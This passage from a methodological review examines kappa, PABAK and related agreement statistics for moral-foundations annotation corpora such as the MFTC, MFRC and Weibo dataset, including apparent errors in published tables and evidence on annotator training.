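The corresponding figure for "no" labels, $2d/(2d+b+c)$, is 0.96. Positive agreement ignores the 910 tweets that neither person marked. It equals the F1 of Ben's labels if Ana's are treated as correct, or vice versa, so it can be compared directly with a classifier's F1 on the same texts. It is not corrected for chance, but two people who each mark a share $p$ of the tweets at random have an expected positive agreement of about $p$, here 0.05.

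### The dispute over rare labels

Feinstein and Cicchetti described the "kappa paradox", in which raw agreement is high but kappa is low. Researchers still disagree about whether this is a defect of kappa.

One criticism of kappa is that it changes with how common a label is, even when the annotators' skill stays the same. If each tweet has a correct answer, and two annotators each get it right 95% of the time, whether the answer is yes or no, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of tweets however common the label is. But their kappa is 0.81 if half the tweets are purity tweets and 0.45 if 5% are, while their PABAK is 0.81 in both cases. Someone who uses kappa to compare the annotators' skill on purity with their skill on care will therefore be misled.

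*Measuring agreement among several raters* reports a more basic objection from Gwet, a statistician who proposed an alternative to kappa. Kappa estimates chance agreement from all the labels, including those that annotators chose after careful thought. Two people who correctly see that purity is rare will both say no most of the time, and kappa counts almost all of that agreement as chance. The objection is fair if "chance" means guessing. But $P_e$ can also be read as a baseline, the agreement that would remain if someone shuffled each annotator's labels among the tweets, and kappa then requires no assumption about who guessed.

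PABAK has a worse problem with rare labels. Suppose that two annotators ignore the tweets and each mark a share $p$ of them at random. They agree on $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of the tweets, so their expected PABAK is

$$2\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] - 1 = (1-2p)^2$$

At 5%, that is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Random marking gets the same PABAK as the two annotators who were right 95% of the time.

| Two annotators, 1,000 tweets | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | Positive agreement |
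|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, each marking 5% | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| The same raw agreement, each marking 50% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Each right 95% of the time, label on 5% | 0.905 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Each marking 5% at random | 0.905 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Unlike PABAK, kappa and positive agreement distinguish the last two rows. Ana and Ben's PABAK of 0.84 is only 0.03 above the value expected from random marking. That expected value rises as a label gets rarer, from 0.55 for a label that annotators apply to 13% of texts to 0.92 for one that they apply to 2%, roughly the base rates of care and purity in the MFRC. A table of PABAK values will therefore tend to put the rarest foundations at the top, even if annotators understand them no better than the others.

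The third row also weakens the complaint about kappa. When only 5% of tweets are purity tweets, two annotators with 95% accuracy produce many false alarms, and each marks only half of the tweets that the other marks as purity. The fall in kappa from 0.81 to 0.45 reflects this disagreement, which matters to anyone who wants to use the purity tweets.

Hospital records provide a test with real data. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (Chen, Faris and colleagues, 2009) compared the conditions hospital coders had listed in 4,008 discharge records with those two trained reviewers found in the full charts, using the same 32 conditions. The reviewers found weight loss in 3.74% of patients and the coders listed it for 0.85%, but both recorded it in only 0.47%. PABAK was 0.93, kappa 0.19 and positive agreement 0.21. PABAK was high because of the patients for whom neither the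 reviewers nor the coders recorded weight loss. The coding guidelines gave independent reason to expect poor records, since they told coders to leave out weight loss that did not affect the patient's stay or treatment.

The same study also supports the complaint about kappa. Chen and colleagues built a second sample in which the coders had listed a heart attack for exactly half of the patients. Kappa for heart attacks rose from 0.71 to 0.88, though the coders and reviewers had done nothing differently. Corpus builders also choose samples in ways that change how common a label is. For each topic in the MFTC, Hoover and colleagues picked the 500 tweets with the highest DDR scores for each virtue and vice, and added about 500 with scores near zero. A random sample would have had fewer moral tweets and probably lower kappas. Chen and colleagues conclude that PABAK and kappa usually shouldn't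 be treated as measures of the same thing, though they also cite Vach, who considers the effect of prevalence on kappa negligible.

Hoover and colleagues report both Fleiss's kappa and PABAK, citing Sim and Wright's *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) for the adjustment. They argue that kappa is hard to interpret when positive cases are scarce, and they conclude from PABAK that agreement is "reasonably high". For purity in the Black Lives Matter tweets, for example, kappa is 0.28 and PABAK is 0.91. Their warning about kappa is sound, but their conclusion doesn't follow for rare labels, because PABAK would be high for those in any case. In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which covers labelled Chinese posts, Cao, Hu and colleagues also report both measures and describe PABAK as the more reasonable one when categories are uneven.

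Other replacements for kappa have the same weakness. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the annotators' average rate, so chance agreement is smallest when the label is rarest, the reverse of kappa. Ana and Ben get an AC1 of 0.91, and annotators who each mark 5% of cases at random get about 0.90. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B, which gives 0.92 for Ana and Ben and 0.90 for random marking. They prefer it partly because it stays close to raw agreement when most cases fall in one category, but that is an advantage only if raw agreement on a rare label deserves a high score.

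Reporting several statistics avoids most of the problems with reporting only one. Chen and colleagues ask for kappa, the base rate, positive and negative agreement, and the share of cases in each cell of the two-by-two table, from which a reader can compute the other figures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which studies language models that label the safety of other models' answers, similarly reports alpha, pairwise kappas and raw agreement, because the labels for some questions are nearly all "no".

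### What counts as good agreement?

Authors often translate kappa into words with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Krippendorff's customary thresholds for alpha are stricter, at 0.80 for reliable data and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. An alpha of 0.65 is thus "substantial" on one scale but below Krippendorff's minimum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, calls kappas above 0.6 generally acceptable and those above 0.8 strong.

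None of these cut-offs is based on measuring how much harm a given amount of disagreement does. Chen and colleagues describe the Landis and Koch ranges as arbitrary, and James says they are not universally accepted. James also cites Wong and colleagues, who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and prefer to compare a result with what a repeat of the same annotation achieves. The agreement needed also depends on how the labels will be used. Labels that are too noisy to classify a single tweet may be good enough to compare the averages of two large groups of tweets, as long as the errors are similar in both.

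Applying the scale to PABAK is harder to defend. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* does this for automated medical reminders. One reminder has a kappa of 0.10, which the scale labels "slight", and a PABAK of 0.85, which it labels "almost perfect". The label changes in the same way for Ana and Ben, and for two people who each mark 5% of tweets at random.

Describing kappa with a single word such as "fair" also leaves out how uncertain the estimate is. James recommends reporting a confidence interval. For Ana and Ben, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.27, which covers both "slight" and "fair". Only ten of the thousand tweets provide evidence that the two annotators recognise the same thing as purity.

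## How much do annotators agree?

Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.16 is realistic. In the MFTC, trained annotators' kappas for purity range from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on the topic of the tweets, and most of their other kappas are below 0.4. A few corpora have agreement figures near 0.8 or above, but those come from teams that gave their annotators fixed rules or talked through disagreements, so they don't show that readers would agree that well without rules or discussion.

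### Seven topics on Twitter

Hoover and colleagues chose topics that they expected to contain a lot of moral language and that differed politically. They associated Black Lives Matter (5,257 tweets) with the left, All Lives Matter (4,424) with the right, the 2016 US presidential election (5,358) with both, and Hurricane Sandy (4,591) with neither. The other topics are the Baltimore protests over Freddie Gray's death (5,593), the #MeToo movement (4,891), and hate speech and offensive language (4,961, reused from another team's collection).

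Moral tweets were too rare for a random sample, so Hoover and colleagues picked most of the tweets for their high DDR scores. This found more moral tweets in some topics than in others. By majority vote, annotators judged 30% of the Black Lives Matter tweets nonmoral, compared with 69% of the Baltimore tweets and 90% of the hate-speech tweets. They took the 500 tweets with the highest purity scores in each topic, but only 6 of the 4,961 hate-speech tweets received the purity label.

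The annotators were undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California, and ten of the 13 described themselves as at least slightly liberal. They trained together in repeated sessions, and early on they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed labels afterwards. Hoover and colleagues did not try to maximize agreement, because they thought doing so would hide real differences in how people read moral language. They asked annotators to be consistent, but not to take shortcuts that would increase agreement at the expense of their own judgement. Most tweets about All Lives Matter, Baltimore, hate speech and Sandy have three annotators, most election tweets have four, and most Black Lives Matter tweets have five.

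The table gives Fleiss's kappa for each label and topic, followed by PABAK.

| Label | All Lives Matter | Black Lives Matter | Baltimore | Election | Hate speech | Sandy | #MeToo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.25 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.33 / 0.88 | 0.32 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.97 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.85 |
| Harm | 0.20 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.30 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.88 | 0.46 / 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.77 |
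| Fairness | 0.31 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.80 | 0.17 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.94 | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.33 / 0.77 |
| Cheating | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.73 | 0.27 / 0.70 | 0.41 / 0.79 | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.36 / 0.68 |
| Loyalty | 0.23 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.32 / 0.77 | 0.22 / 0.84 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.20 / 0.62 | 0.33 / 0.80 |
| Betrayal | 0.06 / 0.88 | 0.36 / 0.90 | 0.24 / 0.65 | 0.17 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.90 | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.69 |
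| Authority | 0.31 / 0.83 | 0.54 / 0.90 | −0.01 / 0.85 | 0.18 / 0.89 | −0.10 / 0.57 | 0.29 / 0.71 | 0.19 / 0.67 |
| Subversion | 0.19 / 0.88 | 0.53 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.90 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.24 / 0.67 | 0.17 / 0.47 |
| Purity | 0.20 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.91 | 0.23 / 0.95 | 0.19 / 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.98 | 0.16 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.88 |
| Degradation | 0.19 / 0.87 | 0.27 / 0.88 | 0.11 / 0.94 | 0.22 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.80 | 0.19 / 0.89 | 0.28 / 0.52 |
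| Nonmoral | 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.21 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.62 | 0.36 / 0.49 |

Of the 70 kappas for virtues and vices, only one is above 0.6 (loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets), and 59 are below 0.4. The PABAKs are much higher because most of the labels are rare. Purity in the hate-speech tweets has the highest PABAK in the table, 0.98, and one of the lower kappas, 0.10.

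The bottom row shows agreement on whether a tweet has any moral content, which is the first decision in the coding guide. Kappa is 0.57 for the Baltimore tweets and 0.02 for the All Lives Matter tweets, where annotators agreed barely more than they would by chance.

The kappa of −0.10 for authority in the hate-speech tweets probably arose because one annotator used the label freely and the others almost never did. A PABAK of 0.57 means a raw agreement of 0.785, which with three annotators implies a split vote on about 32% of the tweets. Only 29 tweets, under 1%, got the label from two or more annotators, so nearly a third of all the tweets got it from exactly one. If all three had used the label equally often and independently, two or more would have chosen it for about 165 tweets.

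Hoover and colleagues also give a combined kappa for all foundations, ranging from 0.16 for All Lives Matter to 0.38 for Black Lives Matter. For each topic, the combined PABAK is lower than the PABAK for any single virtue or vice, so the combined scores can't be averages of the scores for separate labels. A stricter test, such as whether two people chose exactly the same set of labels, would produce these lower scores.

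### Errors in the published tables

The agreement table in the MFTC paper also has an "All" column, which should cover the whole corpus but repeats the Hurricane Sandy column exactly, in all 12 rows and for both statistics. The kappa of 0.16 it lists for purity is therefore the figure for the 4,591 Hurricane Sandy tweets, not the whole MFTC.

The duplicated numbers do seem to belong to Sandy. PABAK determines raw agreement, and kappa then determines chance agreement, so the two together reveal how often annotators used a label. If $p$ is the share of individual annotations that say yes, then

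$$p(1-p) = \frac{1-\text{PABAK}}{4(1-\kappa)}$$

With the smaller solution for $p$, the duplicated column implies that about 3% of annotations include purity and 3.5% include degradation, so at most about 6% can include either. But in *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) counted the annotations in the whole corpus and found purity or degradation in 9.3%. The duplicated column therefore can't describe the whole corpus, and the real "All" column is missing.

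The label counts for Hurricane Sandy also look wrong. According to the paper, no Sandy tweets are labeled subversion and 179 (4%) are labeled harm. The agreement figures imply that annotators applied the subversion label about 12% of the time and the harm label about 20%. Majority-vote counts can differ from the share of individual annotations, but gaps this large are implausible, especially for harm, which has the highest kappa of any label in the Sandy tweets.

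Counts printed one row too low would explain much of this mismatch. Moving each count up one row gives subversion 451 tweets (10%), harm 790 (17%) and care 971 (21%), all close to the rates implied by the agreement figures. But the correction fails further down the table, where loyalty would get 93 tweets (2%) against an implied 14%. The doubtful counts include the 636 degradation tweets (14%) that Hoover and colleagues use to show how much base rates vary between topics, since the agreement figures imply less than 4%. Recounting the released labels would give more reliable base rates for the Sandy tweets.

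A smaller discrepancy concerns the hate-speech set, which has 4,873 tweets in one table and 4,961 in another. With either number, the seven topics add up to slightly less than the stated total of 35,108.

### Agreement over the whole corpus

Ren and colleagues worked from the individual annotations, which avoids the faulty column. They count 23 annotators, while Hoover and colleagues report 13, and they don't explain the difference. The 13 might include only the people who filled in the background questionnaires, but Hoover and colleagues give it as the total.

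For each foundation, Ren and colleagues classified every annotation as virtue, vice or absent, and then calculated Krippendorff's alpha. They describe agreement as low to moderate for all five foundations, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. The three with lower agreement are also the ones that annotators used least:

| Foundation | Share of annotations with its virtue or vice | Alpha |
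|---|---|---|
| Care | 20.4% | Higher |
| Fairness | 19.2% | Higher |
| Authority | 14.4% | Lower |
| Loyalty | 13.6% | Lower |
| Purity | 9.3% | Lower |

An alpha for the whole corpus is also hard to compare with a kappa for one topic. The average annotator labelled about a seventh of the tweets, and Ren and colleagues found groups of annotators who had no tweets in common. Alpha's observed disagreement therefore comes only from comparisons within these groups, while its expected disagreement uses everyone's labels on every topic.

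Pooling tweets from different topics can make alpha higher than it is within any one topic. Suppose each annotator labels a random 2% of hate-speech tweets and a random 20% of #MeToo tweets as degradation. Alpha is about zero within each topic. If a researcher pools equal numbers of tweets from both, the annotators disagree on 18.0% of pairs, while the expected disagreement for a pooled rate of 11% is 19.6%. Alpha rises to 0.08 only because the annotators use the label more often for #MeToo tweets.

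### Reddit comments and five selected annotators

The MFRC contains 4,821 comments on US politics, 6,489 on French politics and 4,813 on everyday life. The everyday comments come from forums such as r/confession, r/nostalgia and r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For French politics, Trager and colleagues looked for comments about the candidates in the 2017 presidential election. They discarded comments of fewer than about ten words, and drew about half of each of these three groups from the comments with the highest DDR scores, roughly the top 5%.

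Twenty-seven undergraduate annotators trained for two months. Five were then chosen to continue, based on their commitment to the project and their agreement with other annotators. Those five did the rest of the annotation, with at least three labelling each comment.

Selecting annotators for reliability removes careless ones, but it can also remove careful ones who read a text differently from most of their colleagues. Suppose 18 of the 27 annotators always label offers of prayer as care and the other nine always label them as purity. Two annotators picked at random would agree on a prayer comment about 54% of the time. The nine would have lower reliability scores despite being perfectly consistent, and if the final five all came from the other 18, they would always agree on these comments. Their agreement would be a poor guide to how a new annotator, or an ordinary Reddit user, would label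 the same comment.

Some of the five best annotators' advantage on the practice texts may have been luck, which, unlike a shared way of reading, wouldn't carry over to new comments. Even with this selection, Trager and colleagues describe most of the kappas for the corpus as low and the PABAKs as medium to high, as expected with rare labels. Selection probably raised the kappas if it affected them at all, so the original 27 annotators would likely have had lower kappas.

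Splitting the agreement figures by forum makes some of them very unstable. Trager and colleagues calculated agreement for every combination of forum and label, but some combinations have hardly any positive cases. In r/geopolitics, no comment has the purity label by majority vote, only one has the care label, and only one has the loyalty label. Kappa for those labels therefore depends on a few isolated annotations. If nobody had used a label, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

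The MFRC is only a partly independent check on the MFTC. The two teams overlap, both recruited student assistants, and Trager and colleagues adapted the MFRC's coding guide from the MFTC's.

### Tweets from Congress

Johnson and Goldwasser (2018), in *Classification of Moral Foundations in Microblog Political Discourse*, labelled 2,050 tweets by members of the US Congress about abortion, the Affordable Care Act, guns, immigration, LGBTQ rights and terrorism. They used the same ten virtues and vices as the MFTC, plus a nonmoral label. Annotators chose one primary label where possible and could add a second if a tweet contained two thoughts.

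The researchers first tried crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, but most workers usually chose the care or fairness foundation. Two such workers could agree often without distinguishing the foundations well. The researchers then used two annotators, one liberal and one conservative, who reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 on a first batch. The pair discussed their labels, agreed on guidelines and labeled the rest, with a final kappa of 0.79.

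The rules they agreed on explain a good deal of this. Johnson and Goldwasser told the annotators each politician's party and asked them to label from the politician's point of view. The annotators labelled all the Republican tweets together, and then all the Democratic ones. They also gave fixed labels to themes that kept coming up:

| Theme of the tweet | Fixed label |
|---|---|
| Prayers, or the fight against ISIS | Purity |
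| Standing with others, American values, troops or allies | Loyalty |
| Attacks on President Obama or on the Republicans, who controlled Congress | Subversion |
| Health or welfare | Care |
| Limits on laws or rights | Cheating |
| Sarcastic attacks, usually on the other party | Degradation |

With rules like these, two annotators can agree on purity by noticing the word "prayers", and the distribution of labels suggests that they often did. Of the 174 purity tweets, 102 are about guns, because politicians offer thoughts and prayers after shootings. Only 24 are about abortion, where one might expect more talk of the sacred. Subversion is the second most common label, with 419 tweets, as one would expect if every attack on the president or the majority party counts as subversion.

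The kappa of 0.79 measures how consistently two people applied a set of conventions. Those conventions may be reasonable. The politician's party can resolve a real ambiguity, and a research team may have good reasons to treat offers of prayer as purity. But a third reader who knew the theory and not the conventions might defensibly label the prayer tweets as care, since the MFTC's guide allows either label. The earlier figure of 0.67 is more informative, though it is still higher than any kappa in the MFTC table. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.67 is for choosing a main label and the MFTC kappas are for yes-or-no judgements on each label.

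### Italian conversations

Replies are difficult to label because people tend to answer back and change the subject. In *The Expression of Moral Values in the Twitter Debate*, Stranisci, De Leonardis and colleagues studied 862 Italian tweet-reply pairs about immigration and minorities. They started with replies by users who had an anti-discrimination hashtag in their profiles, filtered these with keywords from hate speech research, and then retrieved the tweets being answered.

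Nine students each labelled at least 250 pairs, and two experienced researchers settled the disagreements. For each message, the students picked the single most relevant foundation or "no moral", and separately recorded whether the author was upholding a moral rule or condemning a violation. In one pair, the first tweet, labelled loyalty, complains that a reception centre for migrants costs 100,000 euros a day while Italians struggle. The reply, labelled fairness, compares this with 49 million euros that its author accuses the Lega party of stealing. A reader could easily interpret the first tweet as being about fairness too, but the students could choose only one foundation.

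Stranisci and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa for the replies of 0.17 for the foundation and 0.18 for whether the author upholds a rule or condemns a violation. Agreement was better on the tweets that opened the conversations, and they describe it as fair. The low figure for the foundation fits Hoover and colleagues' experience that annotators agree less on the primary concern than on which concerns are present. The figure doesn't show that Italians, or these nine students, are worse at recognising morality in text.

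### Weibo posts

Cao and colleagues report much higher agreement for 25,671 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. (They also give the total as 25,761, but their label counts add up to the lower number.) Three trained students labelled the posts, which cover seven topics:

| Topic | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting animals | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Volunteers | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Hangzhou Asian Games | 0.69 | 0.74 |
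| Real estate | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Meeting of Chinese and US leaders | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Voluntary army | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| People's livelihood | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The lowest kappa here is higher than the best combined figure for any MFTC topic. Cao and colleagues attribute the high values to topics with explicit moral content. That may be part of the explanation, but the annotators also met to discuss their disagreements and reach a consensus. It is unclear from the description of the procedure whether the kappas were calculated before or after those discussions. If they were calculated afterward, they measure how well the annotators resolved their disagreements, and a kappa of 0.92 would be unsurprising.

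The first row of the table gives a kappa of 0.92 and a PABAK of 0.90, which can't come from separate yes-or-no judgements. With Fleiss's kappa and a yes-or-no label, chance agreement is always at least one half, so kappa can never be higher than PABAK. The figures could come from a single choice among several categories, which would fit the team's decision to keep only the most important labels for each post. In that case they aren't comparable with the figures for single labels in the MFTC. They also cover all the categories at once, so we can't tell from them whether the students agreed less on purity than on care.

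### News articles and labels for parts of texts

The annotation behind the eMFD was not well suited to measuring agreement. The 557 people who finished each read 15 randomly selected articles, for 8,355 readings in total. Agreement can only be measured between people who read the same article for the same foundation, and with about 1,000 articles and five foundations, each combination had about 1.7 readers on average. The five articles that everyone read are much better for measuring agreement, because each had about 110 readers per foundation, but Hopp and colleagues left them out of the dictionary.

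The result would also depend on how one counted a match. Suppose two workers look for loyalty in the story of the night nurses. One highlights "stayed with us all through the flood" and the other highlights only "stayed with us". They agree perfectly if we compare sentences. If we compare words, they share three of the seven highlighted words, and their positive agreement is 0.60.

Other researchers have labelled still smaller units or asked for more information. *EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024) labels moral opinions about individual events in news articles. One article can report a police raid, a protest and a court ruling, and its author may approve of one and condemn another. Annotators could then agree on a label for the whole article but disagree about which event the author was judging. But an article also contains many events that nobody would judge morally, and these would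 raise raw agreement just as unmarked tweets do. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual benchmark, combines moral categories with hate speech and explanations. Two annotators could choose the same foundation but give different reasons, so an agreement figure for the category wouldn't measure agreement on the explanation.

### Which foundations have the lowest agreement?

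Most of the other teams report agreement by topic or as a single figure, so the evidence about individual foundations comes mainly from the MFTC. The simplest summary is each label's average kappa across the seven topics, weighted equally.

| Label | Average kappa | Average PABAK |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Harm | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Care | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.80 |
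| Subversion | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Purity | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Authority | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Degradation | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Betrayal | 0.19 | 0.82 |

Annotators agree most on care and fairness, for both the virtues and the vices. Agreement is low for both poles of authority and purity, while for loyalty it is fairly high on the virtue and low on the vice. Ren and colleagues found the same order with alpha, but they used the same annotations, so their result is not independent confirmation. A different group, the crowd workers who labelled the congressional tweets, often chose care and fairness, which suggests that these two may be the easiest to recognise. This is weak evidence, since people can use a familiar label often and still disagree about where it belongs.

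PABAK tends to be higher for rare labels, so it ranks the foundations very differently from kappa. Purity has the highest average PABAK and harm has the lowest, even though harm has the second-highest average kappa.

Rarity lowers kappa, but it doesn't fully explain why annotators agree less on some labels, such as purity, than on others. In the election tweets, the published figures imply that annotators used care and purity equally often, about 8% of the time, yet kappa is 0.32 for care and 0.19 for purity. In the #MeToo tweets, subversion is one of the most common labels, at about a fifth of annotations, but has the lowest kappa of all. In the Black Lives Matter tweets, kappa is 0.64 for loyalty and 0.39 for harm, although harm has twice as many tweets.

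The ranking of labels by kappa also changes from topic to topic. Purity or degradation has the lowest kappa in only two of the seven topics, Black Lives Matter and Sandy. Authority is lowest for Baltimore and hate speech, betrayal for All Lives Matter and the election, and subversion for #MeToo. A care or fairness label has the highest kappa, or ties for it, in every topic except Black Lives Matter, where loyalty is highest.

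Without the Black Lives Matter tweets, average agreement falls from 0.29 to 0.24 for loyalty and from 0.20 to 0.14 for authority, but barely changes for purity, at 0.19. So agreement on purity is low for nearly every topic, while agreement on loyalty and authority depends heavily on the topic. Someone labeling a new topic can expect low agreement on purity, but would need a trial run to estimate agreement on the other two.

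The corpora differ too much in their tasks for a ranking by kappa to mean much, but the table shows what each figure measures.

| Corpus | Texts | Annotators | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFTC | About 35,000 tweets on seven topics | At least three students per tweet | Mark any of ten virtues and vices | Kappa −0.10 to 0.64 and PABAK 0.47 to 0.98, by label and topic |
| MFRC | 16,123 Reddit comments | At least three per comment, from five students selected out of 27 | Mark any of six foundations, or thin morality | Most kappas low, PABAK medium to high |
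| Congressional tweets | 2,050 tweets | One liberal and one conservative | Choose a primary label, with a second allowed | Kappa 0.67 before shared guidelines, 0.79 after |
| Italian conversations | 862 tweets and 862 replies | Nine students | Choose one foundation | Kappa 0.17 for replies, higher for opening tweets |
| Weibo posts | 25,671 posts on seven topics | Three students, who discussed disagreements | Choose the most important label | Kappa 0.45 to 0.92, by topic |
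| eMFD highlights | About 1,000 news articles | 557 crowd workers | Highlight passages for one assigned foundation | About 1.7 readers per article and foundation, too few for most comparisons |

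## Why do annotators disagree?

Kappa does not distinguish between causes of disagreement. Suppose most annotators label a tweet about night nurses with unfairness and loyalty. The annotators who choose other labels could have very different reasons from one another.

| Cause | What could happen with the nurses' tweet | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | An annotator means to enter LP (loyalty) but types LN (betrayal) | Attention checks, or a second look |
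| Unclear text or missing context | An annotator thinks the nurses "stayed with us" as house guests whom the flood had stranded | The rest of the conversation |
| Overlapping categories | One annotator sees the pay cut as unfair, another as unfair and a betrayal of loyal staff | Clearer boundaries in the guide |
| Different moral views | An annotator who values duty highly sees nurses staying at their posts, and adds authority | Nothing, if both readings are reasonable |

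The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Replacing the annotators won't help if the tweet itself is unclear. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites evidence that managers of annotation projects often treat all low-agreement labels as errors, although widespread low agreement more likely means that the task is ambiguous or impossible.

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement in different ways. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites a scheme that attributes it to unclear labels, ambiguous texts and differences between annotators. The last category doesn't separate careless annotators from thoughtful ones with unusual values, which is the distinction people most want to make for moral labels.

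### Careless errors

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions or making a careless mistake. Such errors are hard to detect in moral labels. Araque and colleagues could catch careless raters by checking their pleasantness ratings against known answers, but there are no known answers for loyalty.

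A minimum annotation time, such as the 45 minutes Hopp and colleagues required, removes annotators who rush, but not those who read a text carefully and then hit the wrong key.

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses a different check on human labels for moral foundations and emotions. The researchers show a language model a text with its human label as an example, then ask it to label the same text. If the model gives a different label even though it could copy the one shown, they take this as a sign that the human label was unreasonable. The method could catch a mistyped label, but a model might also reject a reasonable label because few people would choose it.

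There seems to be no published estimate of how much of the disagreement about foundations comes from carelessness. If carelessness caused most of it, annotators with a strong reason to be careful should agree with each other much more than other annotators do.

### Does training help?

Weber, Mangus and colleagues (2018), in *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*, ran six studies of how people find moral content in news. In the first four, groups with very different amounts of training did the same task. They read political articles from *The New York Times*, Reuters, CBS News and *The Washington Post*. The researchers had chosen these articles partly because they contained words from the original MFD.

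For each article, annotators named the most prominent foundation or said the article had no moral content. They chose from six foundations, the usual five plus liberty, which concerns resentment of people who dominate others. They rated on a five-point scale whether the article leaned towards the foundation's virtue or its vice, then did the same for the second most prominent foundation. They also picked up to four people or organisations in the article and assigned each a foundation.

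All the annotators took an online course of about an hour and had to pass comprehension checks. Two groups of honours students at Michigan State University, one of 5 and one of 14, also attended year-long seminars on the theory, with about two and a half hours of meetings and practice each week. Three research assistants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also had weekly one-hour meetings over two academic quarters. More than 220 other Santa Barbara students took only the online course.

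The table gives the average agreement between pairs of annotators. Weber and colleagues combined the two seminar groups.

| Annotators | Kappa, main foundation | Alpha, main foundation | Alpha, main or second foundation | Kappa, people and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours students, year-long seminar | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Research assistants, weekly meetings | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
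| Other students, online course only | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Weber and colleagues conclude that training made no substantial difference. The honours students had the highest score in every column, and their kappa for people and organisations was more than double that of the students with only the online course, but all the scores are very low. The honours students were going to present their results at a university conference, so they had good reason to be careful, yet they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

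The comparison is between an hour of training and a year of it, so it doesn't cover people with no training. Weber and colleagues also didn't assign students to the groups at random, so honours students who chose a seminar on moral psychology might have agreed more than other students even without the seminar.

*Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) gives limited evidence that annotators with little training can label tweets fairly well. A minimally trained annotator labelled 300 tweets that others had already labelled, and reached an F1 of 0.76 for care and harm and 0.78 for nonmoral tweets. No highly trained annotator took the same test, so it's unclear how much further training would have raised these scores.

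Experience made a clearer difference in *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025). Annotators read short German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and Wikipedia discussions, and decided whether each one moralises, which means using a moral value to support a demand. A call to stop eating meat because animals suffer counts, but a neutral description of research on child poverty does not.

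Five people labelled the same 150 passages using the same detailed instructions. Three were experts: the project leader, with more than two years on the project, and two doctoral researchers, each with more than one. The other two were student assistants with a few months' experience. The experts agreed with one another more than the students did. They also found moralising in more passages, 38% on average, compared with 23–24% for the students.

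This doesn't directly contradict Weber and colleagues, because the labels mark moralising speech acts, not foundations. Two people could agree that a passage uses morality to demand something but disagree about whether the moral value is fairness or care. A yes-or-no question with a checklist is also probably easier to teach than a choice among six foundations.

The experts also agreed partly because they belonged to the project that wrote the definition and had probably discussed many borderline passages together. Becker and colleagues think the experts found more moralising because the project's definition is broader than the everyday idea of it. If so, experience changed what people counted as moralising as well as how consistently they labelled it. There were only two students, so one unusual reader could also account for much of the gap in agreement.

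Discussion can clear up some disagreements quickly. In *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled the same Portuguese tweets and then discussed their differences once, which resolved some misunderstandings about the task and raised agreement. Afterwards, kappa was between 0.61 and 0.80 for seven categories and above 0.80 for the other four. We can't tell from these figures how often the pair corrected a misunderstanding and how often one of them gave up a reasonable reading.

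### Unclear texts and missing context

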